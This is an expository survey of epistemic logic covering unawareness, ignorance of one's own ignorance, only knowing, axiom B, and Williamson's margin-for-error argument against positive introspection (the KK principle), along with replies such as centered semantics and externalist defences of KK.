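A person may also not know something because it has never occurred to them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) gives the example of someone who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. He does not know that they forbid it, and since he has never considered the matter, he does not know that he does not know.

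Dekel and colleagues test whether a model without negative introspection can represent unawareness, using a version of the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog that did nothing in the night. A human intruder would have made the dog bark (state a), a canine intruder would have made the cat howl (state b), and with no intruder there is silence (state c). Watson understands a bark or a howl but draws no conclusion from silence, so P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. In state c he does not know {a}, the event that a human broke in. He also does not know that he does not know it, and so on at every further level, which looks like unawareness.

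Suppose Watson counts as unaware of an event when he lacks knowledge of it at every such level. He is unaware of {a} only in state c, so the event that he is unaware of {a} is {c}. He never knows {c}, since even in state c he considers all three states possible. But at every state he knows that he doesn't know {c}, so he is aware of {c}. In state c, then, he is unaware of the human intruder but aware of the event that he is unaware of the intruder.

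Dekel and colleagues prove that no choice of possibility sets avoids such problems. Let U(E) be the event that the agent is unaware of E. They ask three things of it:

- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she does not know E and does not know that she does not know E.
- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of E.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is unaware of U(E).

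Suppose an agent is unaware of E at some state. By AU introspection she is unaware of U(E), so by plausibility she does not know that she does not know U(E). But by KU introspection she does not know U(E) at any state, so the event that she does not know U(E) contains every state. She therefore does not know the event that contains every state, which is impossible in a model with possibility sets because every possibility set is a subset of that event. So she is never unaware of any event.

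The proof does not use negative introspection, factivity or positive introspection, so dropping axiom 5 allows some kinds of ignorance but does not produce a model of unawareness. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using each state as both the modeller's description of how things might be and the agent's own. If the builder has never thought of the regulations, his descriptions should leave open whether they exist. Dekel and colleagues sketch a model with additional "subjective" states in which some propositions are neither true nor false.

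Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had reached a related result in 1994, which they restate in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (Modica and Rustichini 1999). They count someone as aware of p if she knows p or knows that she does not know it. They also require symmetry, meaning that anyone aware of p is aware of ¬p. Adding symmetry to S4 yields S5, in which everyone is aware of everything.

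One proof of this starts from the claim that the agent is unaware of p, which by definition means ¬K p ∧ ¬K¬K p. The agent cannot know this claim herself, because she would have to know that she does not know p and also know that she lacks that knowledge, which contradicts factivity. So she always knows that she does not know the claim, and by the definition she is aware of it. By symmetry she is also aware of its negation, the claim that she is aware of p.

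Now suppose she is unaware of p. The claim that she is aware of p is then false, so she does not know it. To be aware of that claim, she must therefore know that she does not know it. But since she is unaware of p, she does not know that she does not know p, so she considers possible a world where she knows p. At that world, by positive introspection, she knows that she knows p, and so knows that she is aware of p. She therefore cannot rule out knowing that she is aware of p, which contradicts the requirement that she know she does not know it.

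Dekel and colleagues object to the definition because lacking knowledge at two levels does not imply lacking it at a third. In state c, Watson does not know that there was an intruder, {a, b}, and does not know that he does not know it. Yet he does know that he does not know that he does not know it. Stalnaker raised a different objection. Under the definition, people are aware of something exactly when they are aware that it is possible. We are aware that 1 = 1, so by symmetry we are aware of the claim that 1 ≠ 1, but we are certainly not aware that it is possible. Modica and Rustichini reply that the meaning of "possible" changes during the argument.

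One remedy is to limit which inferences the agent can draw. An ideal reasoner who knows p also knows "p or q", but someone who has never thought of q cannot formulate that conclusion. In the resulting logic, an agent reasons exactly like an S5 agent about the matters she is aware of, and her information partitions the states she can describe.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman 2015) replies that Dekel and colleagues have not ruled out ordinary possible-worlds models. Their proof imposes the three conditions at every state, but the arguments for the conditions concern only states that represent situations the modeller wants to describe. Other states may serve only to specify what the agent fails to know. By AU introspection and plausibility, someone unaware of p does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of p. In a possible-worlds model, she must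 then consider possible a state at which she does know that she is unaware of p. KU introspection fails at that state, which Fritz and Lederman consider harmless because nobody claims that such a state could be actual. They construct a three-state model in which, at the actual state, all three conditions hold and the agent is unaware of something.

They also find a triviality result whose assumptions need to hold only at the actual state. It assumes symmetry and that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of each conjunct. In these models a proposition is a set of worlds, so any event E equals the conjunction of E with the set of all worlds. Someone aware of E is therefore aware of the set of all worlds and, by symmetry, of the empty set. The empty set is also the conjunction of itself with any event F, so she is aware of every event F. Fritz and Lederman avoid this result by distinguishing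 three meanings of "aware": attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. They argue that for two of these notions, awareness of a conjunction does not require awareness of its conjuncts. The requirement is hard to deny for having concepts, the notion that fits people who have never heard of something.

Other models treat worlds differently. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) does not define awareness in terms of knowledge, and it avoids Dekel and colleagues' conclusion by slightly weakening one of their axioms.

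Even if unawareness refutes axiom 5 in its full form, we can still restrict the axiom to what the agent is aware of, so that if she is aware of p and does not know it, she knows that she does not know it. In the logic of Kubono and Tojo, the full axiom fails for explicit knowledge but this restricted version holds. The restriction deals with the house builder but not with the professor, who is aware of the proposition that the seminar is on Thursday. Kubono and Tojo grant that their logic does little to answer doubts about introspection as such. They keep S5 as the underlying logic so that they can study unawareness separately from the errors that a lack of introspection causes.

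### Ignorance of one's own ignorance

Without axiom 5, an agent can fail to know p and also fail to know that she does not know it. If ignorance means not knowing a truth, though, even an S5 agent cannot know that she is ignorant of p, because to know that p is a truth she does not know, she would have to know p. Schwarz sets this as an exercise, and it holds in every logic in which knowledge is closed under consequence. Axiom 5 implies only that she knows she does not know p, which leaves open whether p is true.

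Kit Fine has studied ignorance in S4, and *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (Fan 2025) sets out his definitions. Someone is ignorant whether p, written I p, if she knows neither p nor ¬p. She is second-order ignorant whether p, written I I p, if she is ignorant whether she is ignorant whether p. She is "Rumsfeld ignorant" of p, after Donald Rumsfeld's remark about unknown unknowns, if she is ignorant whether p but does not know that she is.

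In S4, second-order ignorance and Rumsfeld ignorance are equivalent. An agent is second-order ignorant whether p if she does not know whether she is ignorant whether p, and Rumsfeld ignorant if she is ignorant whether p and does not know that she is. Suppose she is second-order ignorant. If she knew p or knew ¬p, then by positive introspection she would know that she knew it, and so would know that she was not ignorant, which contradicts the supposition. She is therefore ignorant whether p and does not know that she is. Conversely, suppose she is Rumsfeld ignorant. She cannot know that she is not ignorant, since that is false, so she does not know whether she is ignorant.

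Fine shows that nobody can know that she is second-order ignorant whether p. Suppose she did know it. Since second-order ignorance implies ignorance whether p, she would know that she was ignorant whether p, and so she would not be second-order ignorant. Thus, if we reject axiom 5 but keep positive introspection, a person can be ignorant of her own ignorance, but she can never know of a particular case in which she is.

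The result depends on positive introspection. It fails in a model with six worlds in a ring, where p is true at three neighbouring worlds and false at the other three, and the agent at each world considers possible only that world and its two neighbours. She knows whether p at the middle world of each group of three and is ignorant at the other four. At every world, she considers possible both a world where she knows whether p and a world where she does not, so she is second-order ignorant whether p. Because this holds at every world, she also knows that she is second-order ignorant.

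Fan shows that adding an operator for Rumsfeld ignorance to a logic of ignorance does not let it express anything new. On any accessibility relation, someone is Rumsfeld ignorant of p exactly when she is ignorant whether p and is also ignorant either whether I p or whether p → I p, where I p means that she is ignorant whether p. Fan therefore interprets the two operators with different accessibility relations, one contained in the other, and axiomatises the resulting logics. Using two relations accommodates the dispute over whether ignorance is a lack of knowledge or a lack of true belief, and it allows someone to be Rumsfeld ignorant without being second-order ignorant.

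### "This is all I know"

Designers of artificial agents often want to say that everything an agent knows follows from its database. Logicians call this "only knowing": an agent only knows q if she knows q and whatever she knows follows from q. Cramer, Pollaci and Bogaerts (2023), in *Mathematical Foundations for Joining Only Knowing and Common Knowledge*, show that negative introspection conflicts with this idea. Suppose an agent only knows q, and p is an unrelated proposition. Since p does not follow from q, she does not know p, and by negative introspection (axiom 5) she knows that she does not know p. But her not knowing p does not follow from q, since q could be true even if she knew p. So she knows something that does not follow from q, which contradicts the assumption that she only knows q. The same argument works for any consistent proposition, so no consistent proposition can be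 all that an agent with negative introspection knows. Cramer and colleagues found that earlier work on only knowing in a logic with negative introspection had overlooked this and wrongly claimed that an agent's only knowing such a proposition was possible.

Factivity causes a smaller problem. "I know p or I know q" cannot be all that an agent knows. If she knows this, then by factivity she knows p or she knows q, but neither p nor q follows from the disjunction, so she must know something more.

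Cramer and colleagues see no comparable difficulty for positive introspection, and they build it into their logic. It does not strictly follow from q that the agent knows q, either, so their construction has her consider possible exactly the worlds where q is true and she knows it. This adds one claim about herself to what she starts from, whereas negative introspection would require adding a claim of ignorance for everything q leaves unsettled.

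They suggest using autoepistemic logic, a formalism for agents who draw conclusions from the absence of knowledge, to redefine what follows from q, but leave the details to future work. The conflict arises because ordinary entailment from q covers none of what an introspective agent knows about herself. It does not show that an agent cannot know her own ignorance.

### Axiom B without positive introspection

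By axiom B, if p is true, then the agent knows that her knowledge does not rule p out. Given factivity and positive introspection, B is equivalent to axiom 5, so anyone who accepts S4 and rejects S5 must also reject B. Someone who doubts positive introspection can consider B separately from axiom 5.

False belief counts directly against B. The seminar is on Tuesday, so by B the professor should know that she does not know it to be on some other day, but she believes that she does know it to be on another day. The derivation from axiom 5 carries over with a small change. If p is false, B applied to ¬p implies that she knows she does not know p. If knowledge implies belief and her beliefs are consistent, she cannot also believe that she knows p. So Bel K p → p, which means that whatever she thinks she knows is true, though she may not know it. With Lenzen's principle that believing is believing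 that one knows, all her beliefs are true. The vat case also counts against B, because accessibility is asymmetric in it.

B therefore needs a notion that does not imply belief. Floridi offers one in his logic of "being informed", which he intends for computers, robots, companies and other agents without minds. He notes that B involves a closed world assumption like the one behind axiom 5. Gregory Wheeler has argued that the notion is still unsatisfactory, because KTB has the theorem

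K(p → K q) → (◇p → q).

Suppose the agent knows that if p is true then she knows q, and she considers possible a world v where p is true. At v she knows q. By symmetry the actual world is accessible from v, so q is actually true. In Aucher's illustration, p is that the agent sees smoke and q is that there is a fire. If she knows that seeing smoke would give her knowledge of fire, then there is a fire whenever she considers it possible that she sees smoke.

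Accessibility is clearly not symmetric if seeing smoke would improve an agent's information, because at the world with visible smoke she could then rule out the actual world, where nothing is burning. A defender of Floridi can answer that an agent who cannot tell whether she is seeing smoke would not get knowledge of fire from seeing it, so the theorem's premise is false. This answer is convincing when the agent's ability to discriminate is equally limited in every situation she considers possible, as when she judges a height by eye. Models of such cases satisfy axiom B but neither positive nor negative introspection.

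## Positive introspection and inexact knowledge

The best-known argument against positive introspection (axiom 4) also concerns judging a height by eye. Timothy Williamson published it in a 1992 article, *Inexact Knowledge*, and reworked it in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Some objections to axiom 4 involve agents with an obvious shortcoming, such as an animal that may know it is snowing but has no concept of knowledge and so does not know that it knows. Williamson's agent has the concept, reflects carefully and draws every relevant conclusion, yet he knows something without knowing that he knows it.

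### The tree argument

Mr Magoo looks out of his window at a tree that is 666 inches tall. He can see that it is not 60 or 6,000 inches tall, but he cannot tell its height to the nearest inch. If the tree were 667 inches tall, he would not know that it was not 666, because only someone with much better eyesight could tell. The same goes for any two neighbouring heights, and Magoo, who has thought about the limits of his eyesight, knows this. Let p_i be the proposition that the tree is i inches tall, to the nearest inch. The argument has five premises:

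- Known margin: for each i from 0 to 665, Magoo knows that he cannot rule out a height of i inches if the tree is in fact one inch taller than that. In symbols, K(p_{i+1} → ¬K¬p_i).
- Starting point: he knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall, K¬p_0.
- Closure: he knows whatever follows from things he knows, at least among the propositions in the argument.
- Positive introspection: if he knows one of these propositions, he knows that he knows it.
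- Factivity: what he knows is true.

Suppose Magoo knows that the tree is not i inches tall. By positive introspection, he knows that he knows this. By the known margin, he also knows that a height of i+1 inches would leave him unable to rule out i inches. By closure, he knows that the tree is not i+1 inches tall. Starting from his knowledge that the tree is not 0 inches tall and repeating this step 666 times, we conclude that he knows the tree is not 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, so at least one premise is false.

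Williamson rejects positive introspection. Closure is hard to give up here, because Magoo has already worked through the deductions, and deduction normally extends what we know. To meet the objection that a conclusion drawn from many premises can be less probable than any one of them, Williamson restates the argument so that each step has a single premise. Let M be the claim that the margin holds at every height, and suppose Magoo knows the conjunction of M and ¬p_i. By positive introspection he knows that he knows it, so he knows the conjunction of M and K¬p_i. The conjunction of M and ¬p_{i+1} follows from that conjunction alone.

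A related argument does not rely on closure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* gives the example of someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, attending to her sensations throughout. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. So if she always knew she felt cold when she did, she would still feel cold at noon. The same argument applies to knowledge that fades just as gradually, with "knows p" in place of "feels cold". If she knows at one moment that she knows p, she still knows p a millisecond later. Given positive introspection, her knowledge of p could then never fade.

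The vagueness of "know" does not explain the result either. In the conditional that Magoo knows, "know" occurs only under a negation, so a stricter standard for knowledge makes the conditional easier to satisfy. Magoo also cannot identify the proposition for which positive introspection fails. To know "I know p but do not know that I know p", he would have to know that he knows p, which would make the second half false. Williamson suggests that this is partly why positive introspection seems so plausible.

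### The chain model

A small model shows that the other premises are consistent once we drop positive introspection. Its worlds are the heights 0 to 100, and each world is accessible from itself and its immediate neighbours. The agent's possibility set is {49, 50, 51} at 50, {0, 1} at 0, and {99, 100} at 100.

At 50 she knows that the height is at most 60. She knows that she knows it if the claim is true at every world within two steps of 50, and each further "she knows that" adds another step. Ten steps up from 50 lead to 60, where the claim is still true, and eleven lead to 61, where it is false, so her knowledge can have ten layers but not eleven. The same method works for other claims.

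| Claim, evaluated at 50 | Largest number of times we can truly put "she knows that" in front |
|---|---|
| the height is at most 50 | 0 |
| the height is at most 51 | 1 |
| the height is at most 52 | 2 |
| the height is at most 60 | 10 |
| the height is at most 99 | 49 |
| the height is at most 100 | no limit |

The second row is a counterexample to axiom 4. At 50 she knows that the height is at most 51, but she cannot rule out 51, where she would not know it, so she does not know that she knows it. Axiom 5 fails too. At 50 she does not know that the height is at most 50, but she cannot rule out 49, where she would know it, so she does not know that she does not know it. Axiom B holds because accessibility is symmetric.

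The margin conditional, p_{i+1} → ¬K¬p_i, is true at every height, because i is always accessible from i+1. The agent therefore knows it, knows that she knows it, and so on. She also knows that the height is not 0, and knowledge is closed and factive, so positive introspection is the only assumption that fails.

An appendix to Williamson's book works out how much iterated knowledge the contradiction requires in the logic KT. For a tree 3 inches tall, the agent would need three layers of knowledge that it is not 0 inches tall, two layers of knowledge of the margin between 0 and 1, and one of the margin between 1 and 2. The margin between 2 and 3 need only exist. If she falls short on any one of these, the others can have any number of layers without contradiction. Positive introspection produces all the layers from a single one, so the contradiction follows quickly.

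In the chain model, an agent has unlimited layers of knowledge only of what is true at every height, and a similar limit applies to common knowledge in groups. These limits depend on a margin of constant width. Williamson describes a space in which the margin at each point equals its distance from a fixed point. On a line with the fixed point at 0, an agent at position 1 leaves open everything strictly between 0 and 2. She has unlimited layers of knowledge that she is not at 0, because she would know it at every position she leaves open, at every position she would leave open there, and so on. But she knows that her position is below 2 without knowing that she knows it, since at 1.5 she would leave open 2.5. Accessibility is no longer symmetric, because she leaves open 0.4 when she is at 1 but would not leave open 1 if she were at 0.4. The simplest margin models give the logic KTB, while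 models with varying margins give only KT.

Williamson doubts that this space represents knowledge accurately, but others have pursued the idea that we can have unlimited layers of knowledge about some things we know but not others. Goldstein defends this view by denying the margin principle. Fiat (2025) argues in *Knowing to infinity* that the view is consistent with the principle. Axiom 4 fails on both accounts, since it would give us unlimited layers of knowledge about everything we know.

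### Objections to the margin

The description of Magoo's eyesight directly supports the margin. Williamson also derives margins from two general assumptions. One is that knowledge requires safety, so someone who knows p could not easily have been wrong about it. *Logic 2* motivates this with a man looking at the only real barn in a valley full of fakes. He truly believes that it is a barn but does not know it, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. The other assumption is that rough judgements do not respond to tiny differences. Someone who believes that a tree is at most fifty feet tall could easily have believed the same of a tree an inch taller. If she knows that the tree is at most fifty feet tall, then by safety her belief about the taller tree would also have been true, so the actual tree must be at least an inch under fifty feet.

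Égré (2006) points out in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge* that safety alone does not produce a margin for error. Someone can know that 5 is prime although the neighbouring number 6 is not, because she would not believe that 6 is prime. Margins apply only where beliefs are too coarse to follow the facts exactly.

Several critics deny that knowledge requires safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh. A man drinks a glass of pure water next to a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she very nearly did, she would have put an undetectable poison in the water. His belief that the water is pure could easily have been false, but he seems to know it. This may well refute a general safety condition, but it does little to weaken the safety requirement in Magoo's case. The risk of error in the water case comes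 from another person's plans, while Magoo's errors would come from the same rough judgement on which his belief rests.

Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, finds a gap in the derivation, which does not work when the quantity in question has the same value in all close cases. Suppose a factory makes artificial trees that are always exactly 666 inches tall. Magoo cannot judge a tree's height to the nearest inch, but there is no close case in which the tree is an inch taller and he is wrong about it. Margins therefore do not follow in every case of inexact knowledge. But Williamson needs them in only some cases to refute axiom 4, and most trees could easily have been slightly taller. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, defends the margin premise against the charge that it depends on an implausible reading of safety or on further assumptions no better than those in the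 paradox of the heap. Ramachandran (2012), in *The KK-principle, margins for error, and safety*, rejects three strategies drawn from Williamson's book for showing that axiom 4 fails even in the most favourable circumstances.

A different objection concerns estimates whose maximum error is fixed. Suppose a woman estimates that a tree is 55 feet tall and concludes that it is between 50 and 60 feet tall, because in these conditions she is never off by more than 5 feet. The tree is exactly 50 feet tall. Her conclusion is true and her method is sound, so she seems to know her conclusion, although it would have been false of a slightly shorter tree. Williamson replies that to know this, she must also know that her estimate is off by at most 5 feet, and it is off by exactly 5. She bases that belief on a rough impression of the distance and the light, and she could easily have held it when her estimate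 was off by a little more. Her knowledge of her own accuracy therefore also requires a margin for error.

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend accounts of knowledge on which this reply fails. In the version that *Logic 2* formalises, someone knows p if she is in a state that guarantees p under normal conditions, and conditions are in fact normal. If errors of up to 5 feet are normal, the woman knows that the tree is between 50 and 60 feet tall at any height in that range, including the edges. She would know this at every height she leaves open, so positive introspection holds, and she does not first need to establish how accurate she is. But if the tree is exactly 50 feet tall, she knows that it is at least 50 feet tall, even though she would believe the same thing falsely if it were slightly shorter. Anyone who finds safety compelling will deny that she knows it at 50 feet.

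### Whether Magoo knows his margin

A defender of axiom 4 can also accept that Magoo's knowledge has a margin but deny that he knows about it. Williamson agrees that people have only inexact knowledge of their own margins, because they have to judge their eyesight, the distance and the light. He treats the chain model, where knowledge of the margin has unlimited layers, as an idealisation. But the tree argument requires only one layer of knowledge about each pair of neighbouring heights. Under axiom 4, that layer implies all the others, so the defender must say that for some pair of neighbouring heights, Magoo does not know that he cannot tell them apart. This is hard to believe of a man who has thought carefully about his eyesight, and harder still if we divide the scale into millionths of an inch.

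The denial must apply at the lowest height Magoo leaves open. Suppose that height is 640 inches. Then he knows that the tree is not 639 inches tall. If axiom 4 holds, he also knows this at every world he leaves open, including one where the tree is 640 inches tall. Every reply that keeps axiom 4 needs some account of that world, where he sees a 640-inch tree and knows that it is not 639 inches tall.

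Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré argue that "know" has two meanings in the tree argument. Égré writes K_π for perceptual knowledge, which Magoo gets by looking, and K for reflective knowledge, which includes what he knows about his own perceptual knowledge. The margin of error comes from his eyesight, so the premise should be K(K_π¬p_i → ¬p_{i+1}). Positive introspection holds for reflective knowledge, and when Magoo knows something by looking, he also knows by reflection that he knows it by looking. Suppose he sees that the tree is not i inches tall. Then he knows by reflection that it is not i+1 inches tall. He has inferred this rather than seen it, so the margin premise does not apply again and the argument stops.

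Josh Snyder objected, in a message to Égré, that perceptual knowledge can be about itself. For example, a patient at the optician's seems to see that she cannot tell an O from a D below a certain size. Égré replies that her visual experience supports this judgement but that she does not see her limits the way she sees a letter. He adds that when someone moves from feeling cold to judging "I feel cold", and then to "I know that I feel cold", the second step requires no further discrimination among sensations. This is plausible for simple judgements, though Égré presents it partly as a question for psychology.

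The distinction also lets Magoo learn too much by reflection. Suppose a tree is 50 inches tall and he can see only that it is between 40 and 60. He sees that it is not 61 inches tall, so if he knows that his margin is at least an inch, he can work out that it is not 60. He can rule out 40 in the same way. But if he knows that his margin is at least ten inches, he can rule out every height except 50. In the chain model, a margin of one is enough for him to work out the exact height, because no two heights have the same possibility set. Geanakoplos's method for correcting lapses of attention, which groups together states with the same possibility set, would therefore also give the agent the exact height. Reflecting on how badly he sees a tree can't tell someone its exact height, so Dokic and Égré's account works only if Magoo underestimates his margin or knows it very imprecisely.

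Williamson can also restate the premise to cover everything Magoo knows, from whatever source. He stipulates that Magoo has finished reasoning and that his reasoning has not overcome the limits of his eyesight. If Magoo knows this, the original argument goes through with a single kind of knowledge. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, rejects the restated premise. On his view, a margin principle describes what an agent knows as a result of an inexact observation, not her state of knowledge in general. Similarly, in the muddy children puzzle, "Nobody knows whether she is muddy" can be true when the children hear it and false once they have reasoned from it. But Cohen's distinction alone does not determine how much Magoo can learn by reasoning from what he sees.

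### Centered semantics

Bonnay and Égré (2006), in *A Non-Standard Semantics for Inexact Knowledge with Introspection*, keep the chain of heights and change the truth clause for knowledge. In the usual semantics, we find out whether an agent at 50 knows that she knows p by moving to her neighbouring worlds and then to their neighbours. In centered semantics, we return to 50 before evaluating the inner "knows". Formulas are true or false at pairs (w, w′), where w is the centre and w′ is the world under consideration. Ordinary facts depend on w′, but knowledge depends on the centre:

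K φ is true at (w, w′) if and only if φ is true at (w, w″) for every w″ accessible from w.

A formula is true at w if it is true at (w, w).

At 50 the agent knows that the height is at most 51, as before. To check whether she knows that she knows it, we evaluate K(the height is at most 51) at (50, 49), (50, 50) and (50, 51). In each case the clause quantifies over the worlds accessible from 50, and the height is at most 51 in all of them. She therefore knows that she knows it, and so on without limit, although accessibility is still not transitive. If the height were actually 51, she would not know that it was at most 51, so her eyesight is no better than before.

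Axiom 5 also holds, for the same reason. The logic of centered semantics is K45, which has both introspection axioms but not factivity, and with margins for error it becomes S5. Someone who rejects axiom 5 because of false beliefs therefore cannot use centered semantics to keep axiom 4 without axiom 5. Égré leaves open whether any natural semantics allows margins for error and validates axiom 4 without also validating axiom 5.

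The tree argument fails at the premise that the agent knows her margin of error. The conditional "if the tree is 49 inches tall, the agent does not know that it is not 48 inches tall" is true whatever the tree's actual height. But at the pair (50, 49), the tree is 49 inches tall and the agent's knowledge still depends on 50, so she knows that it is not 48. The conditional is false at that pair, so at 50 she does not know it. Bonnay and Égré note that in their semantics an agent can fail to know something that is true at every world of a model, which cannot happen in the usual semantics.

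They argue that what someone at 50 knows about her own knowledge should not depend on worlds two steps away. This fits the idea that she has only one state of knowledge to reflect on. But if she cannot rule out that the height is 51, it is natural to ask what she would know if it were 51, and centered semantics instead uses what she knows at 50. *Vagueness and Introspection* compares this approach with Halpern's, which also preserves introspection. Halpern attributes the failure of transitivity to our reports of what we perceive, while centered semantics attributes it to perception itself.

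Bonnay and Égré regard the choice between their semantics and Williamson's as an empirical matter, and they describe intermediate cases. Someone might become aware at 13 degrees that she is not cold, but become aware of that awareness only at 14 degrees, when she would also gain every further layer. In their "token semantics", each step along the accessibility relation uses up one of a fixed number of tokens. One token gives centered semantics, and infinitely many give the usual semantics. With two tokens, an agent at 50 in the chain model knows that the height is at most 51 but does not know that she knows it. She also knows that it is at most 52, knows that she knows this, and so on without limit.

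### Pointers on unmarked dials

Williamson's later models replace the tree with a pointer on an unmarked dial. Suppose the dial has a hundred equally likely positions, and someone who glances at it can tell where the pointer is to within ten positions either way. She knows that the pointer is at one of 21 positions. If it were at any of these positions except the actual one, her possibility set would have shifted, and she would not know this. So the probability on her evidence that she knows it is only 1/21. Williamson (2014), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, accepts that people can know things that they almost certainly do not know on their own evidence. He suggests that some sceptical claims seem more plausible than they should because we neglect this possibility. A defender of axiom 4 can take the same calculation as a reason to reject the fixed margin.

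He also found that such models contained Gettier cases when he added appearances and beliefs. One way to build such a model is to let each state specify both where the pointer is and where it appears to be. The agent always knows the apparent position. She cannot rule out any position whose distance from it is at most the actual error plus one. If the pointer is at 50 and appears to be at 50, she knows that it is between 49 and 51. If it is at 51 and still appears to be at 50, she knows only that it is between 48 and 52.

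Suppose that in both states she believes the pointer is between 49 and 51. When it is at 51, her belief is true and reasonable, but not knowledge. When it is at 50, she knows that it is between 49 and 51, but she cannot rule out that it is at 51, where she would not know this. Axiom 4 therefore fails even though she knows exactly how things appear to her. Axiom B also fails, because at 52, with the pointer still appearing to be at 50, she cannot rule out 50, but at 50 she can rule out 52.

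Centered semantics can be put in a similar form, using ordinary accessibility between states that record both the centre and the actual position. An agent centred on 50 has the same possibility set, {49, 50, 51}, whether the pointer is at 49, 50 or 51. Stalnaker and Greco's accounts give the same result if errors of one position are normal. In Williamson's model, by contrast, a larger error leaves the agent knowing less, even when her belief is still true. Keeping axiom 4 in these cases therefore means counting her belief that the pointer is between 49 and 51 as knowledge when it is at 51, although the dial would look the same to her at 52, where the belief would be false.

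## Other arguments over knowing that one knows

Philosophers disputed positive introspection, which they usually call the KK principle, long before the Magoo example. Hintikka defended it in 1962. Tarnowski (2026), in *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows*, notes that Hintikka took it to be a conceptual truth about knowledge. Hintikka's defence did not assume that people can inspect their own knowledge by looking inward.

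### What a speaker can defend

Hintikka calls a statement indefensible if its speaker would have to withdraw it once she followed out its consequences. An example is "I know that p, but I don't know that I know it". In the second half, the speaker concedes that in some situation compatible with everything she knows, she does not know p. But on Hintikka's account, she knows at least as much in every such situation as she does now, so she still knows p. *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models* (Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada, 2019) quotes the passage where he concludes that whatever justifies someone in saying "I know" also justifies her in saying "I know that I know".

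This argument is about statements and does not obviously carry over to knowledge. G. E. Moore's example "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is also indefensible, yet it is true of anyone who has not noticed the rain. Someone might likewise know p without knowing that she knows it, even if she could never properly say so. Hintikka can rule this out only by appealing to his account of which situations are compatible with her knowledge. That account already amounts to transitivity, so a critic of KK has no reason to grant it.

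In 1970 Hintikka gave an argument about knowledge itself, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs. Evidence for p is conclusive if no further inquiry could give one reason to stop believing p. If someone's evidence for p leaves open that she does not know p, further inquiry could reveal that she does not know it. This would give her a reason to stop believing p, so her evidence is not conclusive. If knowledge requires conclusive evidence, anyone who knows p can therefore rule out that she does not know it. Hintikka did not think that everyday knowledge requires conclusive evidence. He attributed this strong concept of knowledge to many philosophers and criticised it, partly because conclusive evidence would make further inquiry pointless.

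Salow argues in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* that someone can go from a single layer of knowledge to arbitrarily many without her knowledge improving in any way. If she can, this undercuts the objection that KK demands perfect evidence for anything we know, which assumes that each additional "I know that I know" requires a better epistemic position than the last. The assumption has some appeal, since people tend to check their grounds again when someone asks whether they really know.

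### Reliability without reflection

Reliabilists hold that knowledge is, roughly, true belief produced by a reliable process, even if the person knows nothing about the process. Suppose a woman never forgets a face but has no idea whether her memory for faces is good. She recognises a man on a train as her old teacher, so according to a reliabilist she knows who he is. But to know that she knows this, she would seemingly also have to know that her memory is reliable, and she cannot learn that by reflection alone.

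Externalist theories of knowledge require only that a belief stand in the right relation to the world. Internalists hold that we can find out by reflection whether our reasons are good enough, which makes KK natural for them. But neither view settles whether KK holds. Williamson's arguments give internalists reason to doubt that reflection always reveals our own mental states, and an externalist can require knowledge of the reliable process itself. Alvin Goldman came close to this in 1967, when he required anyone who knows something by inference to have correctly reconstructed important parts of the causal chain behind her belief.

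Another objection is that KK would rule out knowledge in dogs and small children, who may lack the concept of knowing. Hintikka could answer that when we say they know things, we use the everyday concept of knowledge, not the strong one. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada report a related case in which someone cannot answer a question at first but answers it correctly a moment later. She seems to have known the answer all along without knowing that she knew it.

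Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, defend the principle that someone who knows p is in a position to know that she knows it. They grant that even this fails for some people, such as those who lack the concept of knowledge or cannot use what they know in inference, so they restrict it to people who are able to infer "I know that p" from p. Closure, they point out, needs a similar restriction, because it faces the same kinds of case:

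- A child may know p but lack a concept that she needs in order to think "p or q".
- A man may know a friend's number only in the sense that his fingers can dial it, so he can't work out that it contains two sixes.
- A lecturer may know that she will teach logic next year, yet lose confidence in this when she asks herself whether she might die in a road accident first. Similarly, someone who remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup may start to doubt it on asking whether she really knows.

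Anyone who models knowledge with possibility sets already ignores such limitations by accepting closure, so it would be arbitrary to invoke them against axiom 4 alone. The woman on the train is a different case, because she has the concept of knowledge and can think about her memory for as long as she likes.

### Externalist defences of KK

Some externalists think that even she knows that she knows. On Greco and Stalnaker's information-based account, a person knows something when conditions are normal and she is in a state that guarantees its truth under such conditions. The woman is in a state of recognition that, under normal conditions, occurs only when the man in front of her is her teacher. So whenever she is in this state and conditions are normal, she knows who he is. Her state therefore also guarantees, under normal conditions, that she knows who he is, so she knows that she knows.

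This works only if whatever is normal is also normal from the standpoint of every normal situation. Sam Carter argued against that assumption in 2019, and argued that without it KK can fail even if knowledge requires no margin for error. The account also makes some knowledge remarkably easy to come by, since by the same reasoning the woman knows that conditions are normal without having checked. The defence of KK in Greco's *Epistemic levels* (2012) also relies on contextualism, the view that the standards for "knows" vary with the conversation. If asking about her memory raises the standards, she may stop counting as knowing who the man is just when she stops counting as knowing that she knows.

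Das and Salow start instead from how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether to bring her address book in case she wants to write postcards. She recalls where each friend lives and concludes that she knows all their addresses, having thought only about the addresses and not about herself. Following the philosopher Alex Byrne, Das and Salow describe her as using the rule "if p, believe that you know p". Whenever she applies it to something she knows, the resulting belief is true, just as a valid deduction from known premises always yields a truth.

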